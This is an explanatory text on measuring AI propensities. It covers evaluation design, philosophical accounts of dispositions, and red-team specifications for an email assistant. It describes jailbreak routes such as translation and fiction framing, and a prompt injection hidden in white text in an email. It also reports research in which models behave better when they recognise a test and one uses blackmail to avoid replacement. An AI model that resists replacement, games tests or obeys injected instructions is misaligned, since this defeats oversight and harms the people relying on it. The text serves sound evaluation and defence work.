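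The result's dependence on the attackers is less of a problem if the evaluator includes them in the claim. For example, "These 50 contestants, with a week and a $20,000 prize, broke the assistant in 30% of scenarios" describes the assistant and the attackers together. Such a claim helps predict what similar attackers would do, as long as nobody reports the 30% as a property of the assistant alone.

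Red teams are also needed for the second of the four steps. An evaluator who hasn't thought of translation won't include a language's rarity among the causes to vary. Once an attacker finds that translated requests work, the evaluator can test languages with different amounts of training data to find where the assistant starts to fail. A response curve can then show whether the attacker found an isolated flaw or one end of a general pattern.

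### What each method predicts in new contexts

The rate of a behaviour in testing predicts its rate in new contexts if those contexts resemble the tested ones and occur in similar proportions. If the proportions change, an evaluator can correct the rate by publishing separate results for each kind of context and reweighting them. This correction can't account for a new kind of context, because the evaluator has no results for it.

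A trait level allows predictions about any question that someone can label with a band. This requires assuming that the same level applies everywhere, from a quiz about gambling to an agent that manages money. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found modest support for this assumption in question answering. They expect traits to matter more for agents and long tasks but haven't tested that.

Labels can also miss features that matter to an attacker. A rubric for rule-following would probably put a request for a forged invoice in the same band whether it is written in English or a rare language, because the assistant faces the same choice. The model would then predict equal success rates, although in the running example the rates are 1% in English and 60% in the rare language.

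An evaluator can use a response curve to predict behavior between the tested points and, with more risk, beyond them. In the invoice table, each extra level of urgency multiplies the odds of a forgery by about 4.5. An evaluator who had tested only levels 0 to 2 could use that pattern to predict the 38% at level 3. The prediction would be wrong if the assistant treated extreme urgency as suspicious and refused everything.

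Voudouris and colleagues want to use extrapolation of this kind for behaviour that is too dangerous to test, such as helping to design a virus. They compare it to estimating the strength of a material without breaking it. An evaluator would measure how a system responds to incentives in harmless tasks that share the structure of the dangerous one, then extrapolate to the dangerous task. They acknowledge that the main scientific challenge is finding features that harmless and dangerous tasks share. A model trained to refuse one subject might respond quite differently to the same incentive in tasks involving that subject.

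The curve is also drawn with everything else held constant, so it can miss a cause that nobody varied. If PropensityBench had used only harmful tool names, the curve for o3's response to pressure would have risen from 2.2% to 10.5%. However precisely an evaluator measured that curve, they could not have predicted from it the 40.3% that followed a change of name. The new name didn't make the task easier or offer the model a reward, so someone looking only for demands and incentives might well have left it out. Voudouris and colleagues allow for other kinds of cause, but an evaluator still has to think of them.

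According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute found information about earlier incidents valuable for assessing how models behave, but says that a full assessment also requires finding failures that no previous model has shown. The institute says that how to find them is an urgent and open technical question.

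## Propensity claims when exceptions multiply

A developer claims that its assistant doesn't forge invoices. Then one customer gets a forgery by asking for it inside a story, another by translating the request, and a third by saying it is for a training exercise. The developer can keep the claim true by adding an exception for each case, but a buyer may start to wonder what the claim still rules out.

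Philosophers have long had the same trouble defining dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass, and their attempts bear directly on how to read a propensity score.

### Finks, masks and mimickers

On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if it would give *r* if it underwent *s*. A fragile glass is one that would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the philosophers who endorsed this analysis. Evaluators rely on something like it when they ask an assistant for a forged invoice and take the reply to show what the assistant tends to do.

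In 1994 C. B. Martin published a counterexample that philosophers call a fink, in which the test changes the property under test. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a device that senses the conductor and makes the wire dead before any current can flow, so every test finds the wire dead even though it was live until then. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), points out that the device could simply be a fast circuit breaker. He adds the example of a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and will cast a spell to toughen it the moment anyone strikes it.

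A developer could do what the sorcerer does. Its staff might recognise an auditor's account and switch the invoice assistant to stricter instructions whenever the auditor logs in. The auditor would then see only refusals, while customers would still be using an assistant that forges invoices.

A mask blocks a property's effect without changing the property, as when packing protects a fragile glass or an antidote is swallowed together with a poison. For an AI system the usual mask is a filter, and the model's tendency to write forgeries will show again if the filter fails.

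Masks are often only partly effective. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn gives the example of bubble wrap that lowers a glass's chance of breaking from 10% to 1%. He proposes that something masks a disposition if the disposition is less likely to show when that thing is present. One can test this by comparing two sets of cases with the same stimulus and conditions, one with the suspected mask and one without. An evaluator can do this by sending the same requests to the assistant with its filter on and off. If the assistant forges 1% of the time with the filter and 10% without it, a buyer who sees only the 1% figure doesn't know how much the low rate depends on the filter.

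A mimicker produces the behaviour when the property is absent. Lewis describes a Hater of Styrofoam who tears apart a styrofoam dish whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish would end up broken if struck, yet it isn't fragile. Similarly, an assistant might write an honest invoice that a faulty billing tool then fills in with another company's bank details. An evaluator who looks only at the finished invoice would blame the assistant.

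Whether this matters depends on the claim. Lewis notes that HIV kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections, and that everyone still calls it a lethal virus. A company that wants to know how often its customers receive forged invoices should count the ones the billing tool caused, but one considering the same model with a different tool should leave them out.

Lewis also describes Willie, a weak pacifist with a very big brother who is neither weak nor a pacifist. People who bother Willie get hurt, but the disposition that protects him is his brother's. Similarly, an assistant may be hard to misuse because its provider reviews conversations and bans accounts. Anyone who reports this as a tendency of the model will wrongly expect the model to stay hard to misuse once the weights are public and the provider can no longer step in.

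### Systems that recognise a test

The closest thing to a fink in current AI systems is evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell that it is being tested. The system itself responds to the signs of a test, so no outside agent like the sorcerer is needed.

Models are fairly good at spotting these signs. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, it reported that the model stated suspicion of a test in about 13% of the conversations produced by an automated auditing program. That figure excludes any unstated suspicion.

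Models can behave very differently when they conclude that they are being tested. In another 2025 experiment, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, and told it to consider first whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so the runs may have differed in other ways. Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found stronger evidence of causation in a study of covert rule-breaking. Awareness of being tested made the behaviour rarer, and lack of awareness made it more common. Their training method had cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but some of that improvement may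 therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

Suppose that a system recognises a test in a share *a* of runs, misbehaves at rate *m*<sub>1</sub> when it does and at rate *m*<sub>0</sub> when it doesn't. The evaluator will measure

$$a\,m_1+(1-a)\,m_0.$$

Given the two blackmail rates, the measured rate is about 45% when *a* is 20% and about 16% when *a* is 80%. A later version of the model could therefore score much better simply because it had become better at recognising tests, even if it behaved the same when it believed the situation was real.

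In early 2026 Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found no serious new misbehaviour. But the model's output included so many references to being tested that Apollo thought the results would provide little evidence either way without much more work.

One might object that a system usually needs time to notice a test, and that it would show its tendency before then. Lewis answers a similar objection about finks. Cracks take time to spread through a struck glass, so a spell cast a moment after the blow can still save the glass. An agent might likewise begin a fraud that takes forty steps, notice at the twelfth that the bank's website is a mock-up, and stop. An evaluator who records only completed frauds would miss the attempt, but one who reads the first eleven steps might catch it.

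Philosophers disagree about how to describe an object with an internal fink. Lewis accepts that a glass can be disposed to break when struck and also, because of another internal property, disposed not to break when struck. Sungho Choi thinks that such a glass isn't fragile. The encyclopedia lists several critics of Choi's view. An evaluator can report the two rates separately, as Lynch and colleagues did, without taking sides.

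### Lewis's revision

Lewis tried to repair the conditional analysis so that finks would no longer refute it. On his account, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property *B*, such as a certain molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to make it break if the glass kept *B* long enough. The sorcerer's glass has such a property. It would lose the property if struck, but it still counts as fragile because it would break if it kept the property.

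For an AI system, this suggests preventing the change that a test triggers and observing how the system then behaves. Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. The method depends on finding the right activity to suppress. Lewis explains why one can't hold everything inside the object fixed. A glass whose internal state stayed fixed when struck would not bend or vibrate, so it wouldn't break. Similarly, a language model whose entire internal state stayed fixed couldn't process the request.

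Masks and mimickers still cause trouble for Lewis's revised analysis. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure when struck and doesn't break. Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, examines why the revision inherits these problems and whether it can be defended. Lewis replies that they concern only how to specify the stimulus and the response. A poison, for instance, is something that would kill if swallowed *without its antidote*. According to the encyclopedia, this reply is in tension with Lewis's principle that intrinsically identical objects have the same dispositions, because an identical glass without packing is certainly disposed to break when struck.

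### "Other things being equal"

Another repair adds a general clause, so that a fragile glass is one that would break if struck, other things being equal. Developers do the same informally when they say a model refuses harmful requests "in normal use".

Martin saw that somebody has to say which circumstances the clause excludes, and all they seem to have in common is that the disposition doesn't manifest in them. Excluding them on that basis makes the claim circular, since it then says only that the glass would break unless it didn't. A full list of the circumstances would avoid the circularity, but nobody can write one. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) quotes Alexander Bird's conclusion that the relevant circumstances are "not finitely specifiable". In one of Bird's examples, a safety system prevents a chain reaction in a pile of uranium above critical mass by inserting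 boron rods. Engineers can always invent another safety system, just as attackers can invent another way to phrase a request to an AI system.

Michael Fara tried to avoid "other things being equal" clauses by starting from statements of habit. "Mary smokes when she gets home from work" can be true even if she sometimes doesn't, because, on Fara's account, a habit statement is true if every exception to it is permissible. Yli-Vakkuri (2010), in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions*, shows that this account reintroduces the clause. If every case in which Mary comes home and doesn't smoke is a permissible exception, then she smokes whenever she comes home, except in the permissible cases. That is the original claim with an "other things being equal" clause attached, and it has little content until someone specifies which exceptions are permissible.

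If a developer can decide what counts as normal use after seeing each failure, no failure can disprove the claim that the model refuses harmful requests in normal use, because the developer can classify every successful jailbreak as abnormal use.

Replacing "normal" conditions with "ideal" ones makes the problem worse. Turyn reports David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's objection that even a sheet of paper would break under ideal conditions for breaking, so everything would be disposed to do whatever it possibly could. Similarly, an evaluator who counted anything a model does under ideal provocation as its tendency would conclude that nearly every model tends to forge invoices.

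Some philosophers think that these clauses do no harm even when they are nearly empty, and others have tried to spell them out without circularity. Schrenk suggests that there are conditions in which fragile glasses always break, even though we can't state them exactly, and that an account can be informative without being a strict definition. People understand "sugar dissolves in water" without a list of exceptions. But a metric has to specify in advance whether a given result counts as a failure, and an unstated clause leaves that open in the cases people will argue about.

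### Listing the exceptions

The remaining option is to write the exceptions into the claim, as Lewis did with the antidote. Manley and Wasserman call this "getting specific". Choi uses it to defend the simple analysis. He holds that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck but is disposed to break when struck without its packing, and both statements match what would happen.

The invoice assistant's developer might first claim that it refuses to forge invoices. Once the first three exceptions are known, the claim becomes that it refuses if the request isn't framed as fiction, is in a widely spoken language, and doesn't mention a training exercise. Each revision makes the claim more accurate but narrower. An attacker can use any exception already on the list, and gets no slower at finding new ones as the list grows.

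Precision doesn't remove the exceptions either. Turyn points out that infinitely many things can mask a disposition. He adds that even if someone fixed every relevant fact, the outcome might still depend on chance, as it ordinarily does with language models.

A narrow claim is still legitimate if its limits are stated in advance. A threat model does this, so an attack within its limits can refute the claim. The developer of the invoice assistant added each exception only after someone had found the failure it covered, so no discovery could ever count against the claim.

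### Counting the cases

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) argue that any analysis of dispositions based on a single conditional faces five further problems, even if it can deal with finks and masks. One is that dispositions come in degrees. A champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler, but a conditional is either true or false. Another is that some dispositions have no particular trigger. A talkative person talks when happy, sad, alone or in company, and a chat assistant that flatters everyone would also lack a particular trigger.

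One proposal is that an object is disposed to do *M* in conditions *C* if it would do *M* in a suitable proportion of *C*-cases, where each case is a specific way for *C* to come about. A glass is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in enough of the possible drops, counting different heights, floors and angles. Drops in which the glass is packed or a sorcerer is watching also count, but they are a small part of the total. They lower the proportion a little without overturning the claim, so nobody has to list them.

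For an AI system, this proportion is the average score *A*, the sum of *w(c)p(v|c)* over contexts. The proportional account therefore gives a defensible meaning to the common practice of reporting a rate, but it leaves the problem of how to set the weights. Counting can't give a proportion, because there are infinitely many ways to drop a glass and infinitely many of them break it. Similarly, a ruler has as many points between 1 and 2 metres as between 2 and 100, but there we can compare lengths instead. Manley and Wasserman mention physical measures that might do the same for dispositions but doubt that they will work.

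There are also unlimited ways to word a forgery request, but an evaluator with records of real conversations can weight each kind of request by how often customers make it. This solves the weighting problem for those customers as long as they keep making the same kinds of requests.

Barbara Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, asks what a "suitable" proportion of cases is suitable for. A fragile glass might break in 70% of drops. Someone who turns violent on a third of evenings has a disposition to be violent in the evening. If we count all situations, including the many in which the glass stands in a cupboard, it breaks in under 1% of them. No single threshold fits all three examples. AI systems also need different thresholds for different behaviors, because forging one invoice in a hundred would be alarming, but making one spelling mistake in a hundred messages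 would not.

Vetter also thinks that each case should be a complete course of events, including the outcome. Suppose a plate has a 99% chance of breaking however it is dropped. It isn't strictly true of any particular drop that the plate *would* break, so on one reading of the proposal the plate scores zero. If we count individual outcomes, it scores 99%. Evaluators of language models should likewise count runs rather than sort prompts into those that work and those that don't.

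In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter goes further and drops the trigger from the definition of a disposition. On her view, dispositions are closer to what a thing *can* do than to what it would do if something happened. Some words require only one case. A pot that someone has smashed was smashable, and a steel bridge is breakable because it can break. "Fragile" requires an object to break in a larger share of cases than most things do. A propensity score measures how fragile an assistant is, but security researchers usually want to know whether it is breakable.

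To avoid comparing infinite sets, Vetter suggests using a finite set of cases that vary as much as possible. She compares Ann, who gets angry whenever anyone shouts at her and never otherwise, with Betty, who sometimes gets angry when people shout, stare, ask her to wait or fail to bring the dessert she wanted. Even if they get angry equally often, Vetter considers Betty more irascible, partly because the situations that anger her are harder to avoid.

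Anyone trying to live peacefully with one of them would choose Ann. But someone who wanted to start a fight at a chosen moment would also choose her, because shouting always starts one. A score that rewards a system for failing in only one kind of situation suits people who want to avoid the failure, but the system with the best score may be the one whose failure is easiest to cause on purpose.

### Achilles' heels

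Manley and Wasserman's best-known example, which Vetter quotes at length, is a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. It survives almost any treatment, but a chain reaction breaks it if it lands on a particular corner at exactly the right angle and force. They use the example to argue against defining fragility by more specific conditions. The block isn't fragile, but a precise definition might specify that exact drop, and the block would then count as fragile. On the proportional account, the one drop that breaks it hardly matters.

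That seems the right way to use the word "fragile", and builders could handle such blocks without special care. But this would be little reassurance if someone who wanted to bring down the building knew about the corner.

Suppose the invoice assistant refuses in 99.9% of contexts, weighted by how often ordinary customers produce them. A customer who asks for a forgery in the usual ways gets one about once in a thousand requests. Suppose also that the failures all come from one odd phrase, which always works. An attacker who tries phrases at random, with the same odds as the customers, will need about 1,000 attempts to find it and can then get a forgery with every request. The table shows the average number of requests needed.

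| Forged invoices wanted | Asking in the usual ways | Finding the phrase, then reusing it | Reading the phrase online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,099 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,999 | 10,000 |

The 99.9% figure is correct in every column. That rate slows the first attacker's search, and a rate of 99.9999% would slow it a thousand times more, but neither protects against anyone who already has the phrase.

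An assistant that had a random one-in-a-thousand chance of complying with any request would also refuse 99.9% of the time. But an attacker could not improve those odds with experience and would need about 10 million requests to get 10,000 forgeries, as would anyone else.

If the developer of the invoice assistant finds the phrase and trains the assistant to refuse it, the score rises from 99.9% to 100%, a change customers will barely notice. But the attacker's success rate falls from 100% to zero until someone finds another phrase that works. An evaluator who watches only the average may therefore miss both the discovery of a serious weakness and its repair.

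KataGo's trouble with large rings of stones was close to this example. The rings are rare in ordinary games, but an attacker trained to build them usually won. KataGo's tendency to blunder was low by any ordinary measure, both before and after the attack.

Manley and Wasserman also describe the reverse case, a crystal glass that breaks in every kind of drop except one. The glass would pass a safety inspection that happened to use only that drop. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also pass, but not by chance, because it is responding to the test.

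### Causes that nobody varied

A response curve of the kind Voudouris and colleagues propose can replace part of the list of exceptions. For example, "It refuses to forge, except when the customer is in a hurry, or in a great hurry, or about to miss a deadline" becomes one curve showing how the system's tendency to forge varies with the customer's urgency.

But as the renamed tools in PropensityBench showed, a curve can miss a cause that nobody varied. An engineer might drop the concrete block flat from heights of one to ten metres and find that it never breaks. The resulting curve would be accurate for flat drops, but it wouldn't show that the block can break when it lands on a corner.

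Adding the right features may not be enough. Suppose the block breaks only when it lands on one particular corner out of eight, at one particular angle out of 90, and with one particular level of force out of ten. Only one of the 7,200 combinations breaks it. An engineer who varies one feature at a time, keeping the other two at their usual values, makes about 108 drops. The block will break in one of them only if the usual values of at least two features are the ones that break it. Testing all 7,200 combinations would find the failure, but each new feature with ten levels multiplies the number of tests by ten, and a request in ordinary language has far more than three features.

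Jailbreaks can depend on combinations in this way. A rare language and a role-play might each fail alone but together get the model to produce the forgery. An evaluator who plotted a separate curve for each would see no effect from either.

Vetter's varied set of cases has the same limit. She suggests varying the circumstances that are causally relevant to the behaviour. We know roughly which those are for a glass, but with a language model, attackers often discover that a circumstance is relevant by exploiting it.

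### Who chooses the contexts

A propensity score is informative when the contexts in which a system is used don't depend on where it fails. A hospital that uses an assistant to write appointment letters can reasonably rely on an error rate measured on last month's letters, since patients don't choose their appointments to confuse the assistant. If the rate is 0.1% and the hospital sends 50,000 letters a month, it can expect about 50 bad ones and hire enough people to check the letters. The hospital can also use the rate to compare two assistants, if it tests both on its own mix of letters and neither behaves differently under test.

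A propensity claim can fail even if no user is malicious. If customers of the invoice assistant want an invoice with last year's date, they will reword the request until they get one, and tell their colleagues what worked. Each is only trying to finish some paperwork, but together they are searching for the assistant's exceptions and sharing them.

A small number of people who know an exception can outweigh everyone else. Let *h* be the share of forgery requests that use the phrase which always works, and suppose that the other requests succeed 0.1% of the time through unrelated failures. The overall success rate is

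$$0.001\,(1-h)+h.$$

If 1% of requests use the phrase, the rate is about 1.1%, eleven times what the evaluator measured. If 10% use it, the rate is about 10%. The assistant still responds to any particular request as it did before. The original 0.1% still holds for customers who don't know the phrase, but nobody can use it to predict *h* for next month.

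## What to specify before the deployment scenario is known

An evaluator who can't predict which exceptions attackers will learn can still decide in advance what would count as a failure and how hard someone must look for one. Other parts of a metric can't be settled yet, such as the exact version of an unfinished product. An attacker's likely spending is also unknown until the evaluator knows what there is to steal. For these parts, the evaluator can set a rule now and work out the value later. For example, a rule could require the testers' budget to be at least twice what an attacker could expect to earn, which would stop the developer from choosing a small budget just before release.

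### What each field prevents

The specification should state what is being tested, including the model version, system prompt, tools, filters and harness. Otherwise a developer can test a model behind three filters and quote the score for the same model without them. The evaluator can't specify version numbers yet, but can decide early to test the product exactly as customers will receive it.

The evaluator can usually specify the behaviour first, because what people want to prevent changes more slowly than the ways of causing it. A definition based on the result, such as "the assistant sends customer records outside the company", covers attacks that nobody has thought of, while "the assistant obeys instructions in a role-play" covers only one kind. The same field should name the judge. In the translation experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, judges disagreed so widely that someone could have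 determined the result by choosing the judge afterwards.

Specifying the attackers' access and knowledge in advance prevents critics from refuting a claim about outsiders with an attack that needs an employee's password, and prevents the developer from dismissing a successful attack as unrealistic afterward. The evaluator can assume from the start that attackers know the design, as Kerckhoffs did for ciphers. But their access depends on who can supply text to the system, which may not be clear until a customer installs it.

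The specification should set a minimum budget, in expert hours, queries or money, that testers must spend searching for counter-strategies before they report that they found none. Without a stated minimum, readers can think a product is strong when the testers only searched briefly.

The rule for combining results determines whether the score is an average or the success rate of the best attack, and how many tries count as one attempt. A developer who chooses the rule after the test can report whichever number looks better. The evaluator can set the rule before the deployment scenario is known, except for the weights in an average over ordinary use, which depend on who the customers are.

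A threshold needs a reason as well as a number. If a company will tolerate *H* dollars of expected harm a year, expects *n* attempts and would lose *D* dollars to each successful one, the highest acceptable success rate is

$$r_{\max}=\frac{H}{nD}.$$

The company can fix *H* before it knows anything about the product, but *n* and *D* depend on where it uses the product. Publishing all three keeps a developer from picking a threshold that the product already meets. It also lets readers see when a threshold is out of date, because doubling the number of attempts halves the acceptable rate.

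The stopping rule determines when the search ends and what happens after a failed test. Suppose a product passes if at most 4 of 200 attacks succeed. A product with a true attack success rate of 5% passes about 3% of the time. If its developer can run the test ten times and report the best result, it passes nearly a quarter of the time.

Finally, the specification should list the changes after which the result no longer applies, so that nobody quotes an old score for a product that has since gained new abilities. The evaluator can write most of this list early, because a new model, a new tool or a new source of text would matter in almost any setting.

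### A specification for an email assistant

Suppose a company wants an assistant that reads incoming email, searches old messages and sends replies. Anyone can send it text. An outsider might add a line in white letters at the bottom of a price enquiry, telling the assistant to forward the latest contract. The company could write this specification:

| Field | Email assistant |
|---|---|
| Subject | The complete product, with its model version, system prompt, filters, mailbox search and send function |
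| Behaviour and judge | An outsider's message causes the assistant to send confidential text to someone not entitled to it. A program looks for planted false records in outgoing mail, and a person reads a sample of the rest |
| Access and knowledge | Attackers can send email and read the replies. They know the design and the defences but have no employee's password |
| Budget | 200 hours of expert work and $5,000 of computing |
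| Combining rule | The experts choose their best method, and testers try it on 200 mailboxes that the experts haven't seen. An attempt succeeds if any of ten emails works |
| Threshold | At most 4 successes in 200 attempts, to keep expected losses below $100,000 a year |
| Stopping rule | The experts use the whole budget. After a failed test, the developer must change the product, and a new team starts with a full budget |
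| Lapse | A new model, prompt, tool or source of text, a published attack on a similar product, a real leak, or six months |

The second row includes a person because an attacker could tell the assistant to paraphrase or encode the records, and the program would miss the altered records.

The company expects ten serious attempts a year and an average loss of $200,000 from each leak, so the formula gives a threshold of 100,000/(10 × 200,000), or a 5% success rate. If at most 4 of 200 attempts succeed, the company can be 95% confident that the method's true success rate is below 5%. No successes in 60 attempts would support the same claim, but a product with a true rate of 1% would fail that smaller test 45% of the time, compared with about 5% for the larger one.

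The budget follows the rule about earnings. With the experts paid $150 an hour, their work and the computing cost $35,000, more than twice the $15,000 the company thinks a thief could get for a stolen contract. The vendor should spend much more on its own tests, because a thief can reuse a method against every company that buys the assistant.

If the product passes, the company knows that the best method these experts found rarely works. Someone may still find a better method, so the company needs the last row of the table.

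### Adding a payment tool

The assistant scores 2 successes in 200, and the company deploys it. Three months later, the company lets it pay suppliers' invoices. Attackers can now steal money directly, so the company expects 100 attempts a year, each costing $50,000 if it succeeds.

| Field | With the payment tool |
|---|---|
| Subject | New, because the assistant has a new tool and new instructions for using it |
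| Behaviour and judge | The definition of a leak stays. The company adds payments that no employee authorised, and the program also checks payment records |
| Access and knowledge | Attackers still know the design. The company has to add anyone who can edit a supplier's bank details |
| Budget | At least $100,000, since a thief could earn $50,000 |
| Combining rule | The method stays, but testers now try it on 460 new mailboxes instead of 200 |
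| Threshold | The company tolerates another $100,000 a year for payments, so the highest acceptable rate is 2%. At most 4 of 460 attempts may succeed |
| Stopping rule | Unchanged |
| Lapse | The list stays, and the new tool triggers it |

The earlier score no longer applies, even for leaks. A payment carries a reference line that the recipient can read, so an attacker might get the assistant to write a customer's details there. The first test could not have found this, because the assistant had no payments to make and the judge looked only at email. In comments on American draft guidance, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) made the general point that risk assessments and safeguards for a model may not apply to applications that others build on it.

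The testers can reuse some of the earlier work by first rerunning the attacks that worked in the first round. If those alone exceed a threshold, the product fails, and the company saves most of the new budget. If they don't work, the experts still have to look for new ones.

The company could also let the assistant pay only accounts that an employee has already approved, and have an ordinary program enforce this. Testers would then examine that program and the approval process instead of estimating how often the assistant pays strangers. They would still have to test whether an outsider can make the assistant pay a genuine supplier twice.

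### What official texts ask for

Developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their mandatory obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code covers models, not the systems other companies build with them, so a company that builds an email assistant on a model it bought has to write its own specification.

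Developers who sign the European Commission's Code agree to define tiers of risk "in terms of model capabilities". The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. Developers must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. But each developer chooses its own tiers, so it can be impossible to compare two companies that both comply.

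The Code calls for tests of "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are what a model's tools and surroundings allow it to do. Because of the "and/or", a developer could argue that it doesn't have to test propensities for every risk. Tiers also must refer to capabilities but only "may" include propensities.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the appendices, which define propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". They list ten, including discriminatory bias, "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI systems. Another, "lack of performance reliability", sounds more like a missing capability.

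The appendices also set a minimum standard for elicitation. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and must test it under conditions that match its expected use, for example by giving it equivalent tools. They must also reduce the risk of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The glossary defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities or propensities to measure the full range it could reach. That makes sense for capabilities, but enhancing a propensity shows how far someone could push the model without showing how it behaves when it isn't pushed.

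A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists this requirement alongside what eight developers report. Its entries include flexible token limits in hacking tests and success within five attempts in some chemical and biological weapons tests. Such details let outsiders judge how hard the testers tried.

The Code is more specific about lapsed results. Developers must report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing a model "would no longer hold". They must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model gains "access to additional tools" or more computing power per answer, if people start using it differently, or after a serious incident or near miss. A better evaluation method can also be grounds for an update. If developers change the model deliberately, they must finish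 the new assessment before releasing the change. They must also report on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

The Code requires companies protecting model weights from theft to consider outside groups equivalent to about ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It specifies no such budget for jailbreaks, and developers decide for themselves which "misuse actors" to match.

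The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps in which developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The institute suggests turning a usage policy such as "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" into a requirement that safeguards prevent such use. Read literally, that requirement would be refuted by a single successful attack, however difficult it was. A developer needs to add the threat actors and assumptions to make the claim testable, though the institute calls adding them "valuable" rather than necessary. The principles also concern users who misuse a model, whereas the email assistant's user is the victim of a third-party attacker.

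The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guidance on misuse (NIST, 2025) is voluntary and aimed mainly at the company that first develops a model. It covers the whole process from threat modelling to monitoring and disclosure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* warned that evaluations may create "a false sense of security" because researchers still understand AI systems and threats poorly. It asked for language that separates what evaluators can do now from what they hope to do later. The threshold in the email specification has the same problem, because the company can count successes precisely but can only guess the number of attackers.

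### From attacker effort to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical chat assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work. The developer has to show that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

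Specialists write requests that represent the help a novice would need. Red-teamers then try to get answers past the safeguards, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). A curve for each red-teamer shows how many requests they fulfilled against how long they spent evading safeguards.

Banning the red-teamers' accounts would interrupt the search, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their record. A separate team determines how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks.

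The next step is to convert time into harm. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers persist. The harm that the protected assistant adds is

$$U=aD\int_0^\infty\big[p_{\text{post}}(t)-p_{\text{none}}(t)\big]f(t)\,dt,$$

where *p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t* with the protected assistant, and *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) the chance with no assistant. Nobody can observe *p*<sub>post</sub> directly, so Clymer and colleagues derive it from the curve for an unprotected assistant, *p*<sub>pre</sub>:

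$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Here *r* is a number of requests, *Q* is how many a novice makes per unit of time, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time it takes to get that many past the safeguards. So safeguards change only how long it takes a novice to get a given number of answers, not what the novice can achieve with them.

Suppose half of all novices give up after 12 weeks and the rest after 36, and that each week's worth of answers costs two more weeks of evasion. Twelve weeks with the protected assistant are then worth four weeks with the unprotected one, and 36 are worth 12. An unprotected assistant would give a 0.2% chance of success after four weeks. The other chances might be:

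| Time spent | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 36 weeks | 0.4% | 5% | 1% |
| **Average** | **0.25%** | **3%** | **0.6%** |

With 100 attempts a year and $50 million of damage from each success, the expected annual harm is $12.5 million without an assistant, $150 million with the unprotected one and $30 million with the protected one. The protected assistant therefore adds $17.5 million a year. It would pass under a $20 million limit, but a jailbreak that removed the extra evasion time would raise the added harm to $137.5 million.

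Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken once many more people can look for jailbreaks, so they have the developer keep testing after release. Red-teamers may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. If the estimated risk is heading for the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices needed time to use the AI's help.

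The model's weak point is its inputs. Experts have to guess how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage they would do, and doubling any one of these guesses can double the result. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but say developers can make all of them conservative, for example by overestimating the number of attempts. If the assumptions are too conservative, however, developers would get many false alarms.

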